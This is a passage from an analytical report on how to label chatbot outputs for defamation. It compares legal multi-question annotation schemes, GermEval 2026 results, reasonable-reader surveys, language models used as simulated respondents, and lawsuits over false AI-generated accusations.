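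The study offers little evidence on whether lawyers agree about factual claims in particular, despite their high agreement scores on that question. The researchers trained a small classifier on the lawyer's answers. It failed to identify a single factual claim correctly but was right about 97.7% of the tweets on that question, so at most 2.3% of the tweets, or about 25, can have been factual claims. With so few, two lawyers answering only "yes" or "no" would agree by chance about 95% of the time. Their published scores, 92.5% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.821, imply a chance rate of only about 58%. The researchers probably counted "question not reached" as a third answer, in which case much of the agreement was about where to stop in the sequence of questions.

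### Does splitting the question help?

The 2019 study had no group of laypeople who judged the offences in one go, so it cannot show how much the separate questions helped. A follow-up by Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2022), included such a group but covered a different offence, incitement to hatred. In it, public prosecutors judged 156 posts that volunteers had made up. With real posts, the prosecutors would have had to open an investigation into each punishable one.

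The prosecutors relied on their training and agreed well with one another. Laypeople who had only the text of the statute agreed very little. Other laypeople answered a series of simpler questions, and they agreed more with one another and with the prosecutors. This is good evidence for splitting a legal judgement into smaller questions, though the offence was not defamation and the posts were not real.

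The improvement had limits. Two paid laypeople answered the questions for a larger set of posts, and a lawyer checked 101 of them. On the combined result, whether a post was punishable, kappa between each layperson and the lawyer was only 0.43 and 0.37. Agreement was higher on whether a post attacked a protected group, at 0.52 and 0.70. The hardest question was whether a post incited hatred, on which one layperson's agreement with the lawyer was no better than chance. Splitting a judgement into steps can show which step is hard, but labellers still have to decide that step.

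### The 2026 competition

GermEval is a series of competitions in which teams build systems to classify German text. The KONVENS conference's call for participants, *Workshops, GermEval, Tutorials* (2026), lists four tasks on harmful tweets, one of which covers sections 185 to 187. Zufall was among the organisers.

The defamation task, Subtask 4, had 3,263 tweets, each with a single true-or-false label for whether it falls under the three sections. The label is true for 415 of them, or about 13%. People in a right-wing extremist network wrote the tweets between December 2014 and July 2016, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. Another 577 tweets, whose labels the organisers withheld, formed the test set.

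The competition scored entries by macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for the "true" tweets and the F1 score for the "false" ones. Both groups count equally, although there are about seven times as many "false" tweets. A program that always answered "false" would classify about 87% of the tweets correctly but score only 0.47.

*Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the winning entry, which scored 0.830 on the test set. Nine models labelled each tweet by majority vote, much like a crowd of human annotators. The researchers trained all nine on the labelled tweets and on 555 "true" examples written by GPT-5.4. They chose different kinds of models in the hope that these would make different mistakes.

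In the team's internal tests, training on the task mattered more than model size. A model with 128 billion parameters scored 0.711 with a carefully optimised prompt, while every model the team trained, including those with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored above 0.80. These scores are averages over each model's three best runs, so they somewhat overstate how well all the models perform.

### How much legal detail a prompt needs

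Few developers will have thousands of outputs lawyers have already labelled, so prompting is often more realistic. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* tests how much legal guidance a prompted model needs. The researchers gave four openly available models four levels of guidance and averaged the scores over several ways of choosing examples.

| Guidance in the prompt | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
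| Numbers and titles of the sections | 0.534 |
| A short description of the rules | 0.567 |
| All six questions in one prompt | 0.559 |
| Each question in a separate prompt | 0.592 |

More detail generally helped, though not steadily, and the choice of model mattered much more. Averaged over all prompts, the best and worst models were about 0.31 apart.

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, scored 0.440 when its prompt contained only the section titles, which is lower than the score for answering "false" every time. It flagged too many tweets, about 2,160 of the 3,263, including all 415 offences. It scored 0.716 when the six questions were in separate prompts, each with up to eight labelled examples similar to the tweet.

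The better result reflects two changes, since the first prompt had neither the questions nor the examples. The researchers did not test prompts with only one of these changes on GPT-5.5, but they did on Gemma-4 26B, the best open model. The table uses the version with all six questions in one prompt.

| Gemma-4 26B | No examples | Eight similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Section titles only | 0.630 | 0.691 |
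| All six questions | 0.676 | 0.733 |

The examples added about 0.06 and the questions about 0.04, whichever came first. For this model at least, examples of how others had labelled similar tweets helped slightly more than the legal questions. Examples picked at random helped almost as much as those picked for similarity.

A crude method also did surprisingly well. It copied the label of the labelled tweet with the most similar wording and scored 0.644, better than three of the four open models averaged at any level of guidance. The researchers suspect that the tweets are so alike that shared words can predict many of the labels. Insults tend to contain abusive words, but the story about Holmen was written in the calm style of an encyclopaedia, so a method that relied on abusive vocabulary would not detect it.

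The models had to answer in one word with their reasoning modes switched off. This is a harsh test of a six-step legal judgement, and models may do better if they can reason before answering.

### From 13% to 1%

With its best prompt, Gemma-4 26B had a precision of 0.445 and a recall of 0.740. It flagged about 690 tweets, including about 307 of the 415 offences. The other roughly 383 were false alarms, which made up 13.4% of the 2,848 tweets labelled "false".

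Those figures depend on how common the offences are. If a share $\pi$ of all items are offences, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the share of harmless items that the model wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose that only 1% of items are offences, which may still be high for a chatbot that mostly answers ordinary questions. Out of 10,000 items, 100 are offences, and the model flags 74 of them. It also wrongly flags 13.4% of the other 9,900, or about 1,330, so only about 5% of its flags are right.

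The researchers also trained a smaller model, Gemma-4 E4B, on the labelled tweets. Its precision was 0.702 and its recall 0.431, so it raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than half of the offences. The next table applies both models' error rates to the same 10,000 items.

| | Prompted Gemma-4 26B | Trained Gemma-4 E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Offences caught, out of 100 | 74 | 43 |
| Harmless items flagged | About 1,330 | About 260 |
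| Precision | About 5% | About 14% |

The prompted model wrongly flags 13.4% of harmless items. At this base rate, that share would have to fall to about 0.75% for half of its flags to be right.

The error rates would probably be different for chatbot answers, although this calculation assumes they stay the same. Many of the harmless tweets are angry political posts that resemble insults, whereas a harmless chatbot answer may be a recipe or a list of someone's publications. A model should wrongly flag fewer of those. But it may also miss more of the damaging answers, because they look less like the examples it was trained on. The calculation is therefore a good reason to measure precision again on real outputs, but it doesn't reliably predict the result.

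Low precision is also less of a problem if people review the flagged items. Reviewers would read about 1,400 items instead of 10,000 and find 74 of the 100 offences, though the developer would have to accept missing the other 26. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* recommends this use, as a first filter for human reviewers.

### What happens to a factual claim

The story about Holmen would stop at question 3, because the accusation of murder is a factual claim. Stopping there makes sense in criminal law, because under the scheme a factual claim can be punishable only if it is untrue. But it seriously limits the scheme's use for testing chatbots, because every hallucination about a person is a factual claim.

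In the original scheme, such a post has its own result, "depends on the evidence". The competition's labels have no equivalent, and the two entries handle these posts in opposite ways. The *MUCnoHARM* prompts that spell out the rules treat a factual claim as not criminally relevant. Its researchers chose to settle undecided cases in favour of the accused, though they add that a first filter could reasonably do the reverse. The prompt that Steigerwald and colleagues used for some of their models explicitly gives factual claims under sections 186 and 187 the label "true".

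Neither entry reports how the organisers labelled such tweets. The organisers released only the final label for each tweet, not the answers to the six questions, and their call for participants names only the three sections. A "false" label could therefore mean that a tweet was harmless, that it was protected opinion, or that it accused somebody of a crime and the annotator stopped at question 3.

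The scores don't settle the question either. If factual claims are as rare in these tweets as in the 2019 set, there are at most about 75 among the 3,263, so a system could get all of them wrong and still score well. The winning models also learned from the labels, which may have mattered more than the wording of a prompt. A high score in this competition is mainly evidence that a system can recognise criminal insults written by people.

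A developer could fix much of this by recording the answer to each question. Someone who stops at question 3 has already found an identifiable target and a damaging statement, but the facts still need checking. The developer could label the item "damaging factual claim, truth unknown" and send it to a person who can check them. *MUCnoHARM* reports a record of this kind for 797 of the tweets, which one researcher labelled question by question to supply examples for the separate prompts.

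It would not make up for the lack of a question about what the post means. Suppose the post about Feldkamp had read, "Since Feldkamp took over the cash box, the club can't even afford seeds." Two annotators might both answer "yes" to question 2, one because the post suggests that he is bad with money and the other because it suggests that he is a thief. Unless they also wrote down what they thought the post implied, a fact checker would not know which charge to check.

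## Experiments on whether the reasonable reader can be measured

People judging whether a statement is damaging can report their own reaction or predict other people's, and the two can lead to opposite labels. Baker's *Defamation and the Moral Community* describes a phone survey of Australians about a report that a man was HIV positive. Only 16% said they would think less of him, but 77% expected the "ordinary reasonable person" to do so.

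Courts ask judges and jurors to predict how a reasonable reader would react to a statement, but rarely hear from actual readers, so nobody normally checks the prediction. The Australian survey was an attempt to check it. More recently, researchers have asked whether language models can stand in for respondents in such surveys.

### What 3,000 Australians thought of ten people

The survey team phoned random residential numbers and, in each household, asked for the adult whose birthday came next. Each of the 3,000 respondents heard about one of ten invented media reports, so 300 people judged each report. The subjects of the reports included a married man in a powerful public office who was having an affair, a doctor who performed lawful abortions, a man whose parent was a criminal, and a woman who had had one sexual relationship before she married. The team adapted all ten reports, some loosely,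 from publications that had led to lawsuits, and left out anything obviously defamatory or harmless.

When interviewers asked respondents whether they would think less of the person themselves, the share who said yes ranged from 11% for sex before marriage to 56% for the affair, the only case with a majority. Baker gives a 40% chance that this majority was due to sampling error, but a standard calculation from 300 answers gives at most 4%, so he may have misplaced a decimal point.

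A third of the respondents, 100 for each report, also judged whether the "ordinary reasonable person living in Australia" would think less of the subject. Across the ten reports, 69% said yes. More than 40% expected this person to disapprove but did not disapprove themselves, while under 3% disapproved themselves but expected this person not to. Communication researchers call this the third-person effect, the tendency to think that a message influences others more than oneself.

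The team tested other names for the imagined person on the remaining 2,000 respondents. Leaving out "ordinary" made no detectable difference to the share who expected disapproval, and leaving out "reasonable" raised it only from 69% to 74%. Many respondents seem to have taken the whole phrase to mean a typical Australian. Some expected the ordinary reasonable person to disapprove more than they did themselves. About half of this group then said they could not regard someone who disapproved as both ordinary and reasonable. Duff (2014), *Defamation Law and Social Attitudes*, reviews Baker's 2011 book of the same title, subtitled *Ordinary Unreasonable People*.

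He favors the explanation that respondents attributed outdated prejudices to the public. He also considers whether they thought other people believe the media too readily, or are quicker than they are to read ambiguous words in a damaging sense. Ambiguity can't explain much, because the interviewers stated the conduct explicitly. They said that the man was having an affair, not that he had checked into a hotel with a woman. The survey therefore measured whether a charge is damaging and didn't test how people work out what the charge is.

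The 16% may be too low, because some respondents may not have wanted to admit a prejudice to a stranger on the phone. Baker cites two earlier experiments. In Albert Gunther's, students overestimated the effect of defamatory articles on others but did not underestimate the effect on themselves. Jeremy Cohen's found some underestimation as well, when the newspaper seemed to favour the person it had defamed. The question also covered only thinking less of the man. Someone could think no less of him and still refuse to share a flat with him, and the law has long counted being shunned as damage to reputation.

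### Lawyers and an imaginary jury

Baker also described the ten reports to eight judges and 28 defamation lawyers. The next table compares some of the lawyers' answers with the verdicts he calculated for a jury of four, the number used in New South Wales. He assumed that jurors would answer the question about the ordinary reasonable person as the survey respondents did, and that the majority would decide the verdict.

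| Report | Lawyers who thought a judge would find it capable of defaming | Lawyers who predicted that a jury would find it defamatory | Chance of that verdict, based on the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affair | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| HIV positive | 89% | 68% | 77% |
| Woman reported her husband to the police over a trivial offence | 82% | 71% | 51% |
| Man is homosexual | 75% | 25% | 67% |
| Man's parent is a criminal | 36% | 18% | 77% |

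He thinks the more experienced lawyers' predictions were not vastly different from the calculated verdicts. For the lawyers as a whole, that is true of the affair and the HIV report but not of the last two rows. The lawyers may have expected real jurors to put prejudice aside in a courtroom, which a phone survey can't reproduce.

The lawyers also seem to have misjudged the law on the woman who went to the police. According to Baker, such a report is not capable of being defamatory under Australian precedent, yet 82% of the lawyers thought it was. A developer who uses lawyers' answers as reference labels should therefore have a second lawyer check them.

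### What the gap does to a labelling question

An obvious way to put the legal test to labellers is to ask, "Would that lower Pell in the eyes of others?" Labellers must then predict how other people would react, so they may base their answers on prejudices that neither they nor most other readers hold.

Suppose that three labellers judge a generated sentence which says that a named man is HIV positive, and the majority decides. If each answers "yes" independently with probability $p$, the chance that the final label is "damaging" is

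$$P = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If the labellers resemble the Australian respondents and report their own reactions, $p$ is 0.16 and the chance is about 7%. If the same labellers, with the same opinion of the man, instead predict the ordinary reasonable person's reaction, $p$ is 0.77 and the chance is about 87%.

Asking about "reasonable people" instead of "people" would probably not help, because the word "reasonable" made little difference in the survey. It would be better to ask two questions and store both answers: "Would you think less of him, or treat him differently?" and "Would most people?" If the answers differ, a reviewer can decide whether the labellers have identified a real risk to the man or just have a low opinion of the public.

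The same gap might affect judgements of meaning, though the survey didn't test this. A labeller who sees no accusation in the sentence about Pell and the café till may still expect less careful readers to see one. Asking labellers "What does this tell you about Pell?" at least doesn't invite them to guess how other people would read it.

### Language models in place of respondents

Surveys on this scale are slow and expensive. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) tests whether language models can simulate lay judgements. It repeats three published experiments using eight models from 2025, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. The models produced nearly 10,000 simulated judgements.

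A model accessed through its developer interface starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, so he can treat each session as a separate participant and show it one version of a story. Its answer can't be influenced by answers about other versions. He ran the experiments with and without personas, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education who leaned Democrat. In the first two experiments, he mainly compared how much the answers changed between versions, since a model's 6 out of 10 may not mean the same as a person's.

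In the first experiment, somebody causes an accident after failing to take a precaution. The versions differ in whether 90% or 10% of people take that precaution, and in whether it is worth its cost. In another experiment, a shopper buys something only to earn reward points, and the clerk lies either about the points or about what the product is. The models' figures in the next table are averages with personas.

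| Scale | Change in the story | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, 21 points | The precaution is common, not rare | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| Negligence, 21 points | The precaution is cheap, not costly | +1.11 | +4.41 |
| How much the lie matters, 7 points | It concerns the points, not the product | +0.85 | +1.40 |
| How far the shopper consented, 7 points | It concerns the points, not the product | +1.04 | +0.35 |

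The effects have the same direction for people and models in every row, although the +1.11 for people could be chance. Their sizes differ considerably. Models reacted about twice as strongly as people to how common a precaution was, and about a third as strongly to the kind of lie when they judged consent.

The last experiment concerned a $2.99 fee hidden in the small print after a company had promised no fees. Like the human respondents, all eight models rated the fee highest on whether a court would enforce it, lower on whether the customer had consented, and lowest on fairness. Five of the eight gave ratings closer to those of ordinary people than to those of respondents from Harvard and Yale law schools, but a five-to-three split could easily be due to chance.

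Arbel argues that the models must have learned from ordinary talk and not from legal textbooks, because the human answers contradict legal doctrine. People think the lie about the points matters more, yet they also think it leaves more of the shopper's consent intact. This is a good argument that the models weren't simply reciting doctrine, but a weaker one against the possibility that they were trained on accounts of the experiments. The human studies appeared in 2020 and 2021, well before these models. Keeping the sessions separate would not stop a model from reproducing the direction of a published result, and Arbel accepts that he can't completely rule out such leakage.

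He concludes that models are better at showing "what tends to matter" than how much it matters. A developer could reasonably use simulated readers to choose which of two wordings to test on people. But English law's threshold of seriousness depends on how much an accusation would affect people's attitudes, and the models got that kind of measurement wrong.

### Twenty-five questions with numerical answers

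*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 models, all released in 2024 or 2025, with 500 people recruited online. The 25 questions included how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half the people estimated the legally reasonable amount, and the rest estimated the ideal one. Each model estimated the reasonable amount 20 times per question, with no persona and no explanation.

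On 23 of the 25 questions, the overall spread of answers differed between models and people by more than chance would explain, though often only moderately. The researchers detected no difference on the other two, which asked how late a building project may reasonably finish and how many inappropriate comments a coworker may make before someone should report them. The next table gives some of the larger gaps between the median answers.

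| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor after leaving a job | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models generally track human judgement and that no typical answer was "wildly divergent". The second claim is hard to accept for the detention question, where the models allowed nine times as long as people did. The researchers also note that the models' answers seem to favour governments and companies, but they had not designed the questions to test for that.

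The models' answers also resembled those of men, white people, older people and graduates slightly more than those of other respondents. The largest difference was between graduates, at 0.706 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, and people with less education, at 0.687.

The bigger problem with using models as a panel of simulated readers is that their answers were too alike. Nearly all of them gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice, as if the law had fixed a number, while people's answers varied. Such a panel could be unanimous about an ambiguous accusation that would divide real readers, so high agreement among model judges would be weak evidence that the words were clear.

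### Has anyone tested defamatory meaning itself?

Neither Arbel nor Patel and colleagues included a defamation question. Baker describes three experiments on how people expected defamatory reports to affect themselves and others. Cohen's used 132 Stanford students, Gunther's used 128 Minnesota undergraduates, and Laurie Mason's used 79 people called for jury service in California.

In none of these experiments did judges, jurors and labellers read the same ambiguous text and write down the accusation they saw in it. The German comparison of lawyers with laypeople comes closer to this, but its scheme, which *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* also uses, does not record what a post implies.

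In one English libel case, a judge had to decide how people without legal training would understand a criminal charge, a question that a survey could put to them directly. In April 2015 prosecutors announced charges, including "making indecent images of children", against Vladimir Bukovsky, a Soviet dissident living in England. English courts have held that "making" an image includes downloading it. Bukovsky, who pleaded not guilty, sued over the announcement because he thought readers would take it to mean that he had been present while someone abused children.

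Antoniou and Akrivos (2017), in *Indecent images and defamatory meaning in late modern societies*, argue that the scandal over the broadcaster Jimmy Savile and similar cases have made ordinary readers suspicious, and reasonably so. They conclude that courts should not expect such readers to prefer the milder meaning. The paper reports no experiment. A survey could test whether readers have become more suspicious, but not whether their suspicion is reasonable.

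### An average or a norm?

This leads to a dispute about whether the reasonable reader is an average of real people or a standard that readers ought to meet. A large enough crowd is the right instrument for measuring an average, but no sample can settle what such a standard requires.

Arbel divides legal standards into descriptive, normative and mixed ones. He thinks simulated people are most useful for descriptive standards, such as whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer. For normative standards, such as whether a precaution was worth its cost, a survey can at most show that a judge has made a value choice. Many standards, including negligence and consent, are mixed. He doesn't say which category defamation belongs to.

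The media law scholar Eric P. Robinson argues for the descriptive side, according to a summary by the US National Communication Association. American courts often accept opinion polls in other kinds of case but rarely in defamation. He thinks they should use polls more in defamation cases because the law treats damage to reputation as a social phenomenon.

Simons (2024), in *Defamatory in Whose Eyes?*, gives a strong reason for a mainly descriptive test. People often shun others for irrational or illegitimate reasons, and the injury is still real. A shopkeeper who loses customers over a false rumour is harmed even if a court rules that better people would have stayed.

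Some case law supports him. The English ruling that it can be defamatory to say that a woman was raped makes no sense under a purely normative test, because nobody ought to think less of her. In the Australian case *Hepburn v TCN Channel Nine* (1983), which Baker discusses, the court considered whether it could be defamatory to say that a doctor performed lawful abortions. One judge thought it enough that the words lowered the doctor's reputation among an "appreciable and reputable section of the community", even if others admired the doctor, so he did not have to decide which group was right about abortion.

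Deciding who counts as "reputable", or "respectable" in the American version of the rule, is a value judgement. One judge told Baker that if most people in a rural area were racist, a court still would not adopt their standard, because it would conflict with discrimination law and "some very fundamental moral principles". The New York judge who held that calling someone gay is no longer defamation per se relied on both changed public attitudes, which a survey can measure, and a moral decision not to give legal force to the remaining prejudice.

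Simons handles such cases with a narrow exception that denies a claim if allowing it would go against an important public policy, such as the rules against discrimination. The drawback is that a person who loses friends or work over the statement gets nothing.

Baker distinguishes four readings of the law, which help show what a survey can do. They differ in whether a court looks for the majority's view or a sizeable group's, and in whether the public or the court decides whose views count. The table applies each reading to the 16% who said they would think less of the man with HIV.

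| Whose disapproval is needed? | Who decides which views count? | What the 16% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Most people | The public | Not defamatory |
| A sizeable group | The public | Defamatory, if 16% is enough and the public accepts such people as ordinary and reasonable |
| Most people whose views count | The court | Probably not defamatory |
| A sizeable group whose views count | The court | Depends on whether the court excludes the prejudice |

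Most of the lawyers he interviewed seemed to hold the view in the first row, though many had hardly thought about it and some contradicted themselves. The judges differed too, with one calling *Hepburn* an "aberration" and another calling it "quintessential". A developer who only tells labellers to apply the legal test therefore leaves them to choose among rules that specialists disagree about.

### Where defamation's reader falls

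Defamation law's reasonable reader is partly descriptive and partly normative, and the balance differs between deciding what a statement means and deciding whether it is damaging. The question of meaning is largely descriptive. The UK Supreme Court relied on how people scroll through Facebook, and the judge in Lord McAlpine's case relied on what Sally Bercow's followers probably knew. A good survey could show these factual claims to be wrong. The normative parts are the rule that excludes readers who are naive or avid for scandal and the English rule that only one meaning counts.

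Even without those exclusions, the idea of an average reader is poorly suited to questions of meaning. Patel and colleagues could calculate a median because their questions had numerical answers, but the two ways Asda's shoppers understood "no aspartame" have no midpoint. A survey can show how many people hold each view, but someone still has to choose one meaning or accept both.

Damage involves more value judgements, because English law asks how right-thinking people would react. For many accusations this makes no practical difference. If a chatbot falsely accuses a named person of a serious crime, nearly everyone would think less of that person, and Simons points out that they would be justified if the accusation were true. The two approaches give different results for statements about illness, sexuality, religion and political loyalty, so a developer most needs to decide in advance whose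 disapproval counts, and how many people must share it, for outputs on these subjects.

Once a developer has made those choices, they can get the numbers by surveying a sample of people, but an ordinary annotation crowd may be the wrong sample. It may consist of three paid labellers rather than 300 randomly chosen adults, and people who sign up for online tasks may differ from the public. About 59% of the people Patel and colleagues asked for the reasonable amounts had at least a bachelor's degree. To learn how a false rumour would affect a shopkeeper's standing in a small town, the developer needs answers from people like the shopkeeper's customers.

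## The same outputs under the legal test and under crowd labels

Even after finding the right people to label an output, we still have to decide what to ask them. Five short outputs show how the separate legal questions compare with a single question about harm. The first two come from James Keene's lawsuit against Google, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, and the third from Robby Starbuck's. The fourth is invented, and the fifth is a detail from a web article that Binns and Edwards assume a language model wrote.

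1. Keene "is serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions".
2. Keene's name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth".
3. Multiple women have accused Starbuck of sexual assault and sexual harassment.
4. "Greta Solm became Arthur Hale's carer in January. By April he had rewritten his will and stopped returning his daughter's calls."
5. Reuben Binns is a professor at the University of Cambridge.

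In the table, level 1 means guilt and level 2 means reasonable grounds to suspect. The last column is a prediction, not a survey result.

| Output | Imputation and level | Damaging? | False? | Effect of reader and warning | Likely answer to "Is this harmful?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Life sentence | Keene committed crimes grave enough for life in prison (level 1) | Yes | Yes | A warning may reduce certainty, but the charge stays the same | Yes |
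| 2. "A criminal" | Keene once committed a crime, or Keene is a career criminal (level 1) | Yes | Depends on which | Readers who know his story may choose the milder meaning | Could go either way |
| 3. "Accused" | Starbuck sexually assaulted and harassed several women (level 1) | Yes | Yes, according to Starbuck; Google does not contend otherwise | A general warning doesn't show which part to doubt | Mostly yes, but some labellers may see only a report |
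| 4. The carer | There are grounds to suspect that Solm manipulated Hale for money (level 2) | Yes | Unknown, even if both sentences are true | A warning about factual errors misses the problem | Could go either way |
| 5. Cambridge | None | No | Yes | Hardly any | No |

The two methods would probably agree on the life sentence. The judge in Keene's case, Thomas Durkin, also thought ordinary users would take it as fact. According to Reason, he contrasted Frederick Riehl, who had chosen to use a language model and had seen many signs of error, with someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google and wants a fact. Durkin reasoned that many such users would have no reason to open the Wikipedia page the overview cited, and that the citation made further research seem unnecessary.

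"A criminal" is harder to check because its meaning has to be settled first. Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. He then agreed to inform on a suspected serial killer in exchange for a pardon, and the authorities later expunged his conviction. He told the story in a memoir. The output is true if it means that he once committed a crime, but his record doesn't support it if it means that he habitually commits crimes. The present tense and the contrast with "a celebrity" slightly favour the second meaning.

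Durkin let Keene's claim proceed over three of the four overviews. He did not let it proceed over the statement that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking", which was the closest of the four to Keene's record. A labeller who looked up the guilty plea might call output 2 harmless because it is true, while another might call it harmful because it is damaging. They would seem to disagree about harm, although they had answered different questions.

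The output about Starbuck raises two questions of fact: whether any women accused him, and whether he did what they said. It is the first of the 22 outputs from *Starbuck v. Google LLC* in Adams (2026) and dates from 14 August 2025. Starbuck says in his complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, that nobody had accused him of such crimes before Google's statements. If that is right, a fact-checker can show that the sentence is false by finding that the accusers don't exist, without investigating an assault. If there were real accusers, the repetition rule would make it necessary to determine whether he did what they said, and a fact-checker may have no way to do that.

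In Solm's case, the fact-checker might stop too early. Hale's solicitor and daughter might confirm both sentences, yet Hale may have left everything to charity and quarrelled with his daughter about something else. The charge would then be false even though every stated fact was true. Under the English ruling on Elaine Chase, grounds for suspicion must normally come from the suspect's own conduct, so a fact-checker would look for evidence of Solm's actions, such as arranging the meeting with the solicitor.

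Output 5 is false because Binns works at Oxford, but being a professor at Cambridge is no disgrace. If the output were "Binns says he is a professor at Cambridge", readers who know where he works could suspect him of lying about his job, and that implication would be an innuendo.

Under the single question, outputs 4 and 5 could both be labelled "harmless", even though one might ruin a carer with two true sentences and the other would do Binns very little harm.

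### Where the courts differ

Whether output 4 counts as damaging also depends on the court. The table shows how the main rulings differ on the points that would affect a label.

| Ruling | Whose reading counts? | Must the court choose one meaning? | Evidence of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English rulings such as *Stocker* | A reasonable reader of that publication | Yes | The publication and common knowledge |
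| *Walters*, Georgia | A reasonable user like Riehl, and Riehl himself | Not at issue | Chat logs, warnings and sworn testimony |
| *Starbuck*, Delaware | A third party who "would understand" the charge | Not at issue | Only the complaint so far |
| *Keene*, Illinois | An ordinary person using Google | Not at issue, though Illinois law favours reasonable innocent meanings | Only the complaint and its exhibits so far |
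| Munich publishers | An unbiased and reasonable audience | An implied claim counts only if readers must draw it | The overview, its layout and its links |

In all five rows, the court judges the statement by how a reader other than the person suing would understand it, and none of the courts relied on a survey. The courts would readily agree that saying someone received a life sentence is damaging.

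Courts might well disagree about Solm. An English judge could find that the sentences mean there are grounds to suspect her. An Illinois court would reject a claim of defamation per se if a reader could reasonably take them to describe a sick man putting his affairs in order. The Munich judges' test would probably exclude the accusation too, because a reader could understand the sentences without suspecting her. A developer therefore has to choose a rule for hints, but the choice makes little difference for direct accusations of serious crime.

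The evidence also differs. An English judge could rule on Solm's case from the page alone, but the American judges expect to learn what appeared on the user's screen.

### The case for replacing the single label

The main advantage of the legal questions is that they give each label a reason that others can check. A developer who disputes the label on output 2 can say that "career criminal" is the wrong imputation, and a reviewer can compare that imputation with the output's wording. They have much less to discuss if the record contains only "harmful: yes".

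Separate answers are also easier to correct. If a reporter later finds a woman who did accuse Starbuck, the fact-checker's answer may have to change, but the lawyer's view of what the sentence means can stay the same. With a single label, the whole item would need relabelling, and nobody could tell which part of the old answer was still correct.

The link to liability is less direct but still useful. After a complaint like Keene's, a company that records imputations could search its test results for "Keene is in prison" and find several wordings of the same error, while a search for the exact sentence might find only one. Once someone has complained, it is harder for the company to claim it didn't know about the error. A label of "not damaging" would not protect the company if a court disagreed.

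In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that the general tools of the common law already suit new technologies, including language models that defame people, and that new statutes often do more harm than good. His argument is about legislation, so it supports using legal tests in annotation only indirectly. A test that judges have applied to telegrams, newspapers and tweets will probably work for chatbot answers too. But those judges heard arguments from lawyers and had far more time per sentence than a labeller gets.

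### Objections and replies

One objection is that there is no single legal test to adopt. Binns and Edwards call libel "remarkably unharmonised across legal systems", and say legal systems differ on who counts as a publisher, whether intention matters and which defences exist. For example, an English judge ruled in 2009 that Google was not the publisher of search snippets that attached words like "scam" to a company's services, because software had produced them without human review. A Canadian court followed that ruling and an Australian one rejected it. Moody (2026) writes in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* that the Munich decision was new because it held Google liable for an overview's content.

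Labellers can ignore most of these differences. They can see that the word "scam" damages a business without deciding whether Google published it. The objection is stronger for hints, mild insults and accusations of conduct that only some communities disapprove of. In those cases, the developer has to pick a rule and state it.

Lawyers' time is a more practical problem. At three minutes per output, a lawyer would need 500 hours to label 10,000 outputs. That rules out having lawyers label everything, but few outputs need a lawyer. If cheaper methods handle all but 200, the lawyer needs only ten hours. This saving depends on the cheaper methods not screening out damaging outputs.

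A lawyer's reading may also reflect that lawyer's background. English law tolerates this in judges, but developers can reduce the problem by asking two lawyers to write their imputations separately and by showing them what lay readers wrote. This would expose one person's unusual reading, but not a prejudice that everyone shares. If the lawyers and lay readers all think that carers are usually after the money, they will all find the accusation against Solm, and none of them will notice that part of it came from their own prejudice.

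The last objection is that courts developed these tests to decide lawsuits after publication, while a developer wants to prevent harm before release. Binns and Edwards point out that someone in Binns's position would probably care more about keeping the words out of future answers than about winning minimal damages. That is a good reason not to copy the rules on damages. It is a weaker reason to reject the tests for what a statement means and whether it is damaging, since a developer has to identify the bad answers before it can prevent them.

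The legal test leaves out some kinds of harm. Adams records Starbuck's fear that someone will attack him or his family over the false accusations, and his allegation that the FBI is investigating death threats against him. A label for damage to reputation doesn't measure that danger, so a tester who cares about it needs a separate field for it.

Crowd labels also cannot supply the evidence of impact that a court may want. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac alleged that a Google overview had falsely identified him as a convicted sex offender. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*, he said in his lawsuit that organisers cancelled a concert after seeing it. Labellers could have predicted that the accusation would put organisers off, but their labels could not prove that this happened.

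### Accuracy without damage

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires whoever controls personal data to keep it accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay, whether or not the errors cause damage.

noyb (2025) relied only on the accuracy rule when it complained to the Norwegian authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. It called the murder story defamatory and said the story could harm Holmen if it spread in his home town, but the rule did not require noyb to show that anyone else had read it. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggested a fine.

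noyb had used the same principle in 2024 for a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong, as reported in The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024). The accuracy rule can therefore cover both a wrong birthday and an invented double murder. It would catch the error about Binns, which defamation law ignores. It might miss the hint about Solm, because every fact in the output could be correct. A label for accuracy is a useful addition to a label for damage, but a developer who had only the accuracy label couldn't use it to put the murders ahead of the birthday.

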